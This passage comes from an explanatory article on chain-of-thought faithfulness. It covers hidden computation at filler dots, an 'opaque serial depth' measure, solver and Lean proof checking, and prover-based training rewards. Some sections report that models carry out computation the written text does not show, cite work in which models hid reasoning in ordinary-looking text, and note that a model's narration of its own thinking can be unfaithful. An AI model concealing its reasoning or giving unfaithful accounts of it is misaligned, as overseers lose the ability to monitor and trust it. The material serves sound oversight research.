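However, even when a model can't attend to the prompt while answering, it can still use information from the prompt that the written steps don't contain. The vectors at the positions of those steps were computed with attention to the prompt, and the model can still attend to them.

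### Dots and wrong steps that help

Models can use this hidden route even when the text means nothing. In the control experiment by Wei and colleagues, a row of dots gave no benefit, and Lanham and colleagues found the same in 2023. But according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers could learn to use dots with special training, and Greenblatt then found that recent commercial models could do so without it. Counting up to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions with three linked facts.

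Brauer and colleagues tested open models that had to answer immediately, with or without meaningless text between the question and the answer.

| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a recalled fact, such as Mozart's age at death | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Add two recalled facts, such as two atomic numbers | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Give the last letter of a capital city's name, or a similar letter | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
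| Solve a chain of simple equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Solve a chain of simple equations | Kimi K2 | 18.4% | 36.4% |

Dots, numbers in order and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. Scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question didn't help. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, also benefited when it wrote the dots itself.

Brauer and colleagues translated the vectors at the dots into the tokens they most resembled. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the first fact appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts were often there but the sum was missing.

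They then replaced the stored vectors at the dots with those from a different question. On the task of adding a number to a fact, this moved the other question's answer from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The vectors therefore affected the answer, even though the dots all looked the same. An automated method recovered the intermediate values from these vectors in 82% to 94% of cases, so researchers with access to the network could usually detect computation that the text didn't show.

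A chain can also improve accuracy substantially without being valid throughout. After Garcia removed the answer sentences, Qwen2.5-3B still scored between 90% and 94% when any one third of the solution was corrupt, compared with 6% when it saw only the question. The other two thirds were intact, so this isn't evidence that false statements help in themselves.

Higher accuracy with written steps is weak evidence that the model used their content. A fairer comparison would replace the steps with the same amount of filler. A drop in accuracy would then show that at least some of the content mattered, while no change would show that it wasn't needed.

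Filler dots can't replace written steps in every case. In DeepSeek V3, the intermediate results for the equations appeared at the dots in the same order across layers as when the model answered without filler. With written reasoning, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. The dots seem to give the model more room for computation it can already do in one pass through its layers, whereas writing a result down lets the model use it again from the first layer.

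### When the model can't do without the text

This difference is the basis of an argument for trusting chains on hard problems. If a problem takes more consecutive stages of computation than the network can perform between one written token and the next, the model must write down intermediate results and use them, so the chain contributes to the answer. The theorems on serial computation support this argument for inputs that grow without limit, but whether it holds for a particular model and problem has to be measured.

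*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a measure called opaque serial depth, which is roughly the length of the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as a written token. If a standard transformer has 80 layers and writes 1,000 tokens, the whole computation can pass through as many as 80,000 layers in sequence, but a path that avoids written tokens can pass through at most 80. Adding dots to the prompt doesn't increase that maximum.

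Opaque serial depth depends on which tokens count as interpretable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts tokens whose meanings the model learned from human-readable material, as long as developers haven't added new symbols or trained the model to use the tokens as a code for something else. By this standard, the depth of open models mostly follows their number of layers and has grown slowly. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, the depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Designs that pass vectors from one token to the next could greatly increase this depth.

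Tests also suggest that models can still do only limited reasoning without writing out the steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of various designs and asked for people's birth years. Every model was at least 99.1% accurate when one step was enough, but most did little better than guessing when they first had to identify another person without writing the name. Only transformers with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage. Much larger models do better, and DeepSeek V3 reached 61% on the letter task. But even Gemini 3 Pro answered only about a third of the three-fact questions correctly with filler.

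So a current model can probably make the two-hop inference that Sam is slow without writing anything. For that problem, a valid chain is poor evidence of how the model reached the answer. It is better evidence when a derivation takes several hundred dependent steps, because no tested model comes close to doing that many without writing.

The model needs some written results, but not every sentence it writes, and a reader may be unable to tell which ones it needs. The results also don't have to be in plain language. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt in which models hid reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave their measure unchanged when reinforcement learning makes chains harder to read.

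The argument also applies only if the model has no easier way to answer. The small Gemma model could copy the professor's guess without doing any arithmetic. A hint can make hundreds of written steps unnecessary, and the model may still write them out.

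## What an external solver or proof checker guarantees

Training can make invalid steps rare in a language model's reasoning, but it can't rule them out. Developers who need stronger assurance combine the model with a rule-based program. The model either translates a problem into formal notation for a solver to work out, or writes a complete formal proof for a proof checker to accept or reject.

### One problem, translated well and badly

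Suppose a user asks this variant of the wumpus problem:

> Sam is a wumpus. Every wumpus is a yumpus. Only yumpuses are slow. Is Sam slow?

The premises don't settle the question. They imply that everything slow is a yumpus, but Sam could be a yumpus that isn't slow.

To use a solver, the developer prompts the model to write each sentence as a formula, followed by a query. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, used prompts of this kind. The word "only" makes the third sentence easy to get backwards:

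| Sentence | Correct translation | Mistranslation |
|---|---|---|
| Sam is a wumpus | wumpus(Sam) | wumpus(Sam) |
| Every wumpus is a yumpus | ∀x (wumpus(x) → yumpus(x)) | ∀x (wumpus(x) → yumpus(x)) |
| Only yumpuses are slow | ∀x (slow(x) → yumpus(x)) | ∀x (yumpus(x) → slow(x)) |
| Is Sam slow? | slow(Sam) | slow(Sam) |

The solver then tests whether the query is consistent with the premises, and whether its negation is. With the correct translation, both are, so the system answers "uncertain". With the mistranslation, ¬slow(Sam) contradicts the premises, so the system answers "true". That conclusion follows from the mistranslated premises by the same five-line derivation as in the original wumpus problem, but it is the wrong answer to the user's question.

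A proof checker would accept the same error. Here is the mistranslated problem in Lean, with a proof:

```
theorem sam_is_slow (Thing : Type) (sam : Thing)
    (wumpus yumpus slow : Thing → Prop)
    (h1 : wumpus sam)
    (h2 : ∀ x, wumpus x → yumpus x)
    (h3 : ∀ x, yumpus x → slow x) :
    slow sam := h3 sam (h2 sam h1)
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, and the rest is the proof. The part `h2 sam h1` applies the second premise to Sam and to the first premise, which proves that Sam is a yumpus. The third premise, `h3`, then gives "Sam is slow". If the model had written `h3 sam h1`, Lean would have rejected the proof, because `h3` requires a proof that Sam is a yumpus and `h1` only proves that Sam is a wumpus. But Lean has no access to the user's English, so it can't detect that `h3` doesn't match what the user wrote.

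### The exact guarantee

Let Γ and φ be the premises and conclusion in English, and let T(Γ) and T(φ) be their translations. If a correct solver reports that the conclusion follows, then

T(Γ) ⊨ T(φ)

The user wants to know whether the premises Γ entail the conclusion φ (Γ ⊨ φ), but a solver or proof checker works on a formal translation of them. Entailment between the translated sentences matches entailment between the originals if the translation preserves the meaning of every sentence, and neither tool tests that.

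Likewise, if a correct checker accepts a proof of a formal statement, the statement follows from its stated premises and the checker's axioms. This is true however the model found the proof, so even a very unreliable model can produce a trustworthy one. The proof must also be complete. Lean lets an author leave a step unproved by writing the placeholder `sorry`, so reviewers have to check that no placeholder or extra axiom remains.

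Rejection means much less, since a missing bracket is enough to cause it.

Adding a solver also means that errors build up with the length of the problem rather than the length of the derivation. If a model translates each sentence correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it translates all of a 40-sentence problem correctly only 67% of the time.

### Planning and execution

Sprague and colleagues used solvers to study why written steps help with symbolic problems. They separated planning, which turns the question into a formal specification, from execution, which works out the result. In one of their questions, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. If Kelly is right, the correct plan is 48 / 1.2, and executing it gives 40. The incorrect plan 48 × 0.8 would give 38.4 even if a computer executed it perfectly.

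The models wrote their plans as Python programs for mathematics and as formulas for logic. They then either answered at once, worked through the plan in writing, or passed it to a Python interpreter or the solver Z3. On many tests, having a plan accounted for less than half of the improvement over a direct answer. Working through the plan in writing helped much more, and using the external program was usually better still. Written steps therefore helped mainly with executing the plan, which conventional software already does reliably.

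Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver. It is universal because a model can write steps for any question, including those with no agreed formal system, such as where on a river to catch water in an upright cup. But written steps rarely helped with such questions. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the improvement from chain of thought came from cases where the question or the response contained an equals sign.

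In *SCOPE*, Zhou and Li (2026) applied the same division of labour to Lean proofs. They trained a very small model (135 million parameters) on generated problems about induction, inequalities and divisibility. A single wrong number is enough to make a proof fail. When the model wrote whole proofs, Lean accepted none of them for the 218 test problems, even though the model predicted 96.4% of tokens correctly on a sample of held-out proofs.

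In the full system, the model chose only the next operation and its arguments from a fixed list. One program did the arithmetic, another wrote the Lean text, and Lean accepted 191 of the 218 proofs. When given the correct operations, the same programs produced valid proofs for all 218 problems, so the 27 failures came from the model's choices. But Zhou and Li designed the operations for these kinds of problems, and a general-purpose system would need a much longer list.

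### Solver-assisted models on newer tests

The models that Sprague and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer ones, allowing each method a single attempt. If the model's formulas had syntax errors, the system guessed at random. On ProntoQA, all four models scored 100% with and without a solver. The other two tests also left little room for improvement:

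| Model | ProofWriter, written steps | ProofWriter, solver | Logic puzzles, written steps | Logic puzzles, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.4% | 98.7% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.9% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.6% |

In 2023, by contrast, Logic-LM raised GPT-4's accuracy on ProofWriter by 11.6 points. Logic-LM could also revise its formulas after an error message, which explains part of the difference, but a model that already scores 98% has almost no room to improve.

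The solver still did better on longer derivations. Wang and colleagues generated problems that needed up to 17 steps. Both methods stayed above 90% on problems with up to five steps, but the solver led by 5 points at six to nine steps, 8 points at 10 to 13, and 14 points at 14 to 17. These results may understate the solver's advantage, because the researchers discarded any problem on which a language model's direct answer disagreed with the solver's, which would have removed many of the problems that models get wrong without a solver.

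On longer problems, accuracy with the solver fell to 76.7% of its level on the shortest problems, while accuracy with written steps fell to 62.2% of its level. The solver is as reliable at 17 steps as at one. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline in accuracy with the solver to translation, since longer problems gave the model more chances to define a predicate inconsistently or apply a rule to the wrong arguments.

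Irrelevant premises had a similar effect. As Wang and colleagues added more of them, accuracy fell from 83.0% to 77.0% with written steps and from 86.7% to 83.7% with the solver. Classical logic is monotonic, so the extra premises couldn't have changed what followed from a correct translation, but they did give the model more sentences to translate.

Small models could often translate the problems into formulas. Qwen3-4B was right on more than 90% of the ProofWriter and ProntoQA problems for which it wrote usable formulas. But the DeepSeek-R1 versions with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters almost never wrote usable formulas, because they wrote attempted solutions in prose instead.

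### Reworded problems

A solver should make a system less sensitive to subject matter, because it would treat "wumpus" and "cat" alike. Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, tested this on 81 FOLIO problems, each paired with a version that had the same logical structure but implausible nouns. In the solver-assisted system, LINC, a language model translated each problem ten times, a theorem prover evaluated each translation, and the most common result became the answer.

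| Model | Written steps, original | Written steps, reworded | LINC, original | LINC, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 61.7% | 60.5% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 72.8% | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.6% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.9% | 90.1% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

LINC's accuracy changed little when the problems were reworded, whereas two of the models did much worse on the reworded problems when they reasoned in prose. But LINC was less accurate than prose reasoning in every comparison, including on the reworded problems, and it was wrong about a third of the time.

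Bansal and colleagues trace many of the errors to missing links between words. If one formula uses the predicate "Dog" and another uses "CuteDog", the prover doesn't connect them, because no premise states that cute dogs are dogs. It then answers "uncertain" even though the conclusion follows. People make such connections without noticing, and a model reasoning in prose makes them too.

Syntax errors were easier to fix. When Bansal and colleagues gave the model the prover's error messages and let it try again, more of its formulas ran, but accuracy fell because the repaired formulas more often had the wrong meaning. Having the model explain each sentence before translating it worked better. On a larger set of 204 FOLIO problems, this raised Llama's accuracy from 58.3% to 68.1%, close to the 70.6% it achieved with written steps alone.

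These results look much worse for solvers than those of Wang and colleagues, probably because the models were smaller and FOLIO's sentences are closer to ordinary English than the simple statements in ProofWriter and ProntoQA.

### Training with a checker's feedback

A prover can also help train a model. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for right answers whether or not the steps were valid. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B a similar reward on 769 logic problems. Its accuracy on hard problems rose from 46.0% to 91.3%, but the share of responses with both a right answer and valid reasoning rose only from 9.0% to 22.0%.

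Their own method, PRoSFI, has the model write a short formal record of each step alongside the prose. For "Sam is a yumpus", the record would give the conclusion yumpus(Sam), the rule, and the numbers of the lines it relies on. A prover checks every record after the model has finished writing, and the result sets the reward:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, every step verified | 1.0 |
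| Right answer, at least one step not verified | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer in the right format | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

With this reward, accuracy was 93.0%, and 76.1% of responses had both a right answer and valid reasoning. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged validity, so both validity figures are approximate, but the difference between 22.0% and 76.1% is probably too large for grading errors to explain.

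*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called PROOF-R1, which keeps a list of trusted facts that starts with the premises. A new conclusion joins the list only if a solver confirms that it follows from facts already there, and a step that relies on anything else fails. The method also traces the final answer back through the steps it depends on. Only those steps earn credit for a right answer, so a valid but irrelevant step like "Sam is loud" would earn none.

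The table shows results before and after training. The first two rows are for ProverQA, the set of logic problems used in training, and the last two are for other sets.

| Test | Right answers | Steps that follow logically | Steps that also fit the rule they name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-9B | 71.8% → 89.3% | 82.6% → 95.0% | 52.5% → 87.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3% → 54.0% | 50.1% → 54.7% | 9.2% → 23.0% |
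| FOLIO | 88.9% → 90.9% | 64.5% → 82.6% | 38.9% → 59.7% |
| ProofWriter | 80.9% → 94.9% | 77.1% → 97.6% | 51.8% → 85.5% |

In the best ProverQA result, 96.6% of Qwen3-8B's steps followed logically. At that rate, about 70% of ten-step chains would be entirely valid if errors were independent.

This training can't make the model sound, because the prover affects only the model's parameters, and the trained model still samples its tokens. A guarantee requires running the prover on each new response and discarding those that fail. Chen and colleagues tried a weaker version of this, sampling several responses and using one that passed the prover if any did. This improved the reasoning further, but when none passed, the system took a majority vote, and that answer had no guarantee.

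Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a response that passes may still contain an invalid claim in its prose, because the formal records may not cover everything the model wrote. Both methods also gave the model the premises in formal notation, so neither tested whether it could correctly translate a problem into that notation.

### Machine-checked proofs of autumn 2026

The strongest results come from models that write formal proofs for a checker. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI settled how many operations it takes to compute a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform, needs about n log n operations for n samples. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, had reported in October that an OpenAI algorithm beat this "in some VERY theoretical sense". The November proof gives the true minimum as about

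n × √(log n)

up to arbitrarily small extra powers of log n. For about a million samples, n log₂ n is roughly 21 million and n × √(log₂ n) roughly 4.7 million, although the formulas leave out constant factors that could be large.

*The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that the claim has a Lean proof, which one outsider has rebuilt and rechecked. The proof applies to linear circuits, in which each gate adds two available values after multiplying each by a constant. For example, the Fourier transform of two samples a and b is a + b and a − b, so two gates are enough to compute it. The proof covers only the number of gates, so it doesn't guarantee that a phone could process sound any faster. Running time also depends on memory access and numerical precision.

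A checker is especially useful for the claim that no smaller circuit exists. Programmers can test a new algorithm by running it, but no number of tests can rule out every smaller circuit for every n.

On the same day, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^2.25. Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the exponent was 2, and had expected a proof of anything higher to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP. A human referee might have been more suspicious of this result than of an expected one, but Lean checks both by the same rules.

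### Whether the formal statement is the right one

A checked proof greatly reduces what people have to read. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the matrix multiplication proof and ran it through two independent checkers, one in C++ and one in Rust, so a bug in one would probably not occur in the other. The proof involved 95,910 declarations, which would be impractical to verify by hand. People still have to read the final statement and the definitions it uses, because a mistake there would make Lean certify the wrong theorem.

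The audit found a gap of this kind, though not an error. Part of the work proves that certain networks must be large to test whether all the items in a list are different. The Lean files did not connect these networks to ordinary logic circuits, so Go Check Yourself proved that connection in Lean. It also constructed circuits of moderate size that perform the test, because the claim that all such circuits must be large would be trivially true if none existed.

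Formal statements sometimes need conditions that the original left out. Lean's *New large value estimates for Dirichlet polynomials* contains a formal version of a 2026 theorem by Guth and Maynard. It requires N > 0, V > 0 and T > 1, with a comment that these assumptions "are necessary but not stated in the paper". A mathematician would probably take them for granted.

Automatic translation of research-level theorems into Lean often fails. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TCSAlgBench*, tried to translate 398 theorems from recent computer science papers. Each Lean statement had to compile. A model then translated it back into English without seeing the original, and two language models compared the English version with the original and checked whether the statement was trivially true. Only 221 statements (55.5%) passed. Yang and colleagues call even these provisional, since two models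 can agree on a wrong translation.

Readers can also misunderstand a correct statement. In October, OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time any program needs to solve the hardest 3-SAT problems. As Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) explains, the result doesn't show that P equals NP or provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem.

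Many AI-produced results lack this protection. The *OpenAI Math Collection* marks which groups of papers have Lean versions and quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

### Proofs that nobody understands

A forward-chaining program's derivation shows both why the conclusion follows and how the program reached it. A Lean proof shows only why the theorem is true, because it leaves out any failed attempts the model made before finding it. The proof may also be too long and detailed for anyone to follow, since Lean doesn't require proofs to be understandable.

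Models can help explain such proofs. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's announcement that it was releasing a model's narration of its thinking with each of the ten solutions. OpenAI's *reasoning walkthroughs* introduce the ideas under headings such as "How a packing becomes a Fourier linear program", which could help a mathematician learn the method and use it elsewhere. But Lean checks only the formal proof, so a narration can be as unfaithful as any other chain of thought.
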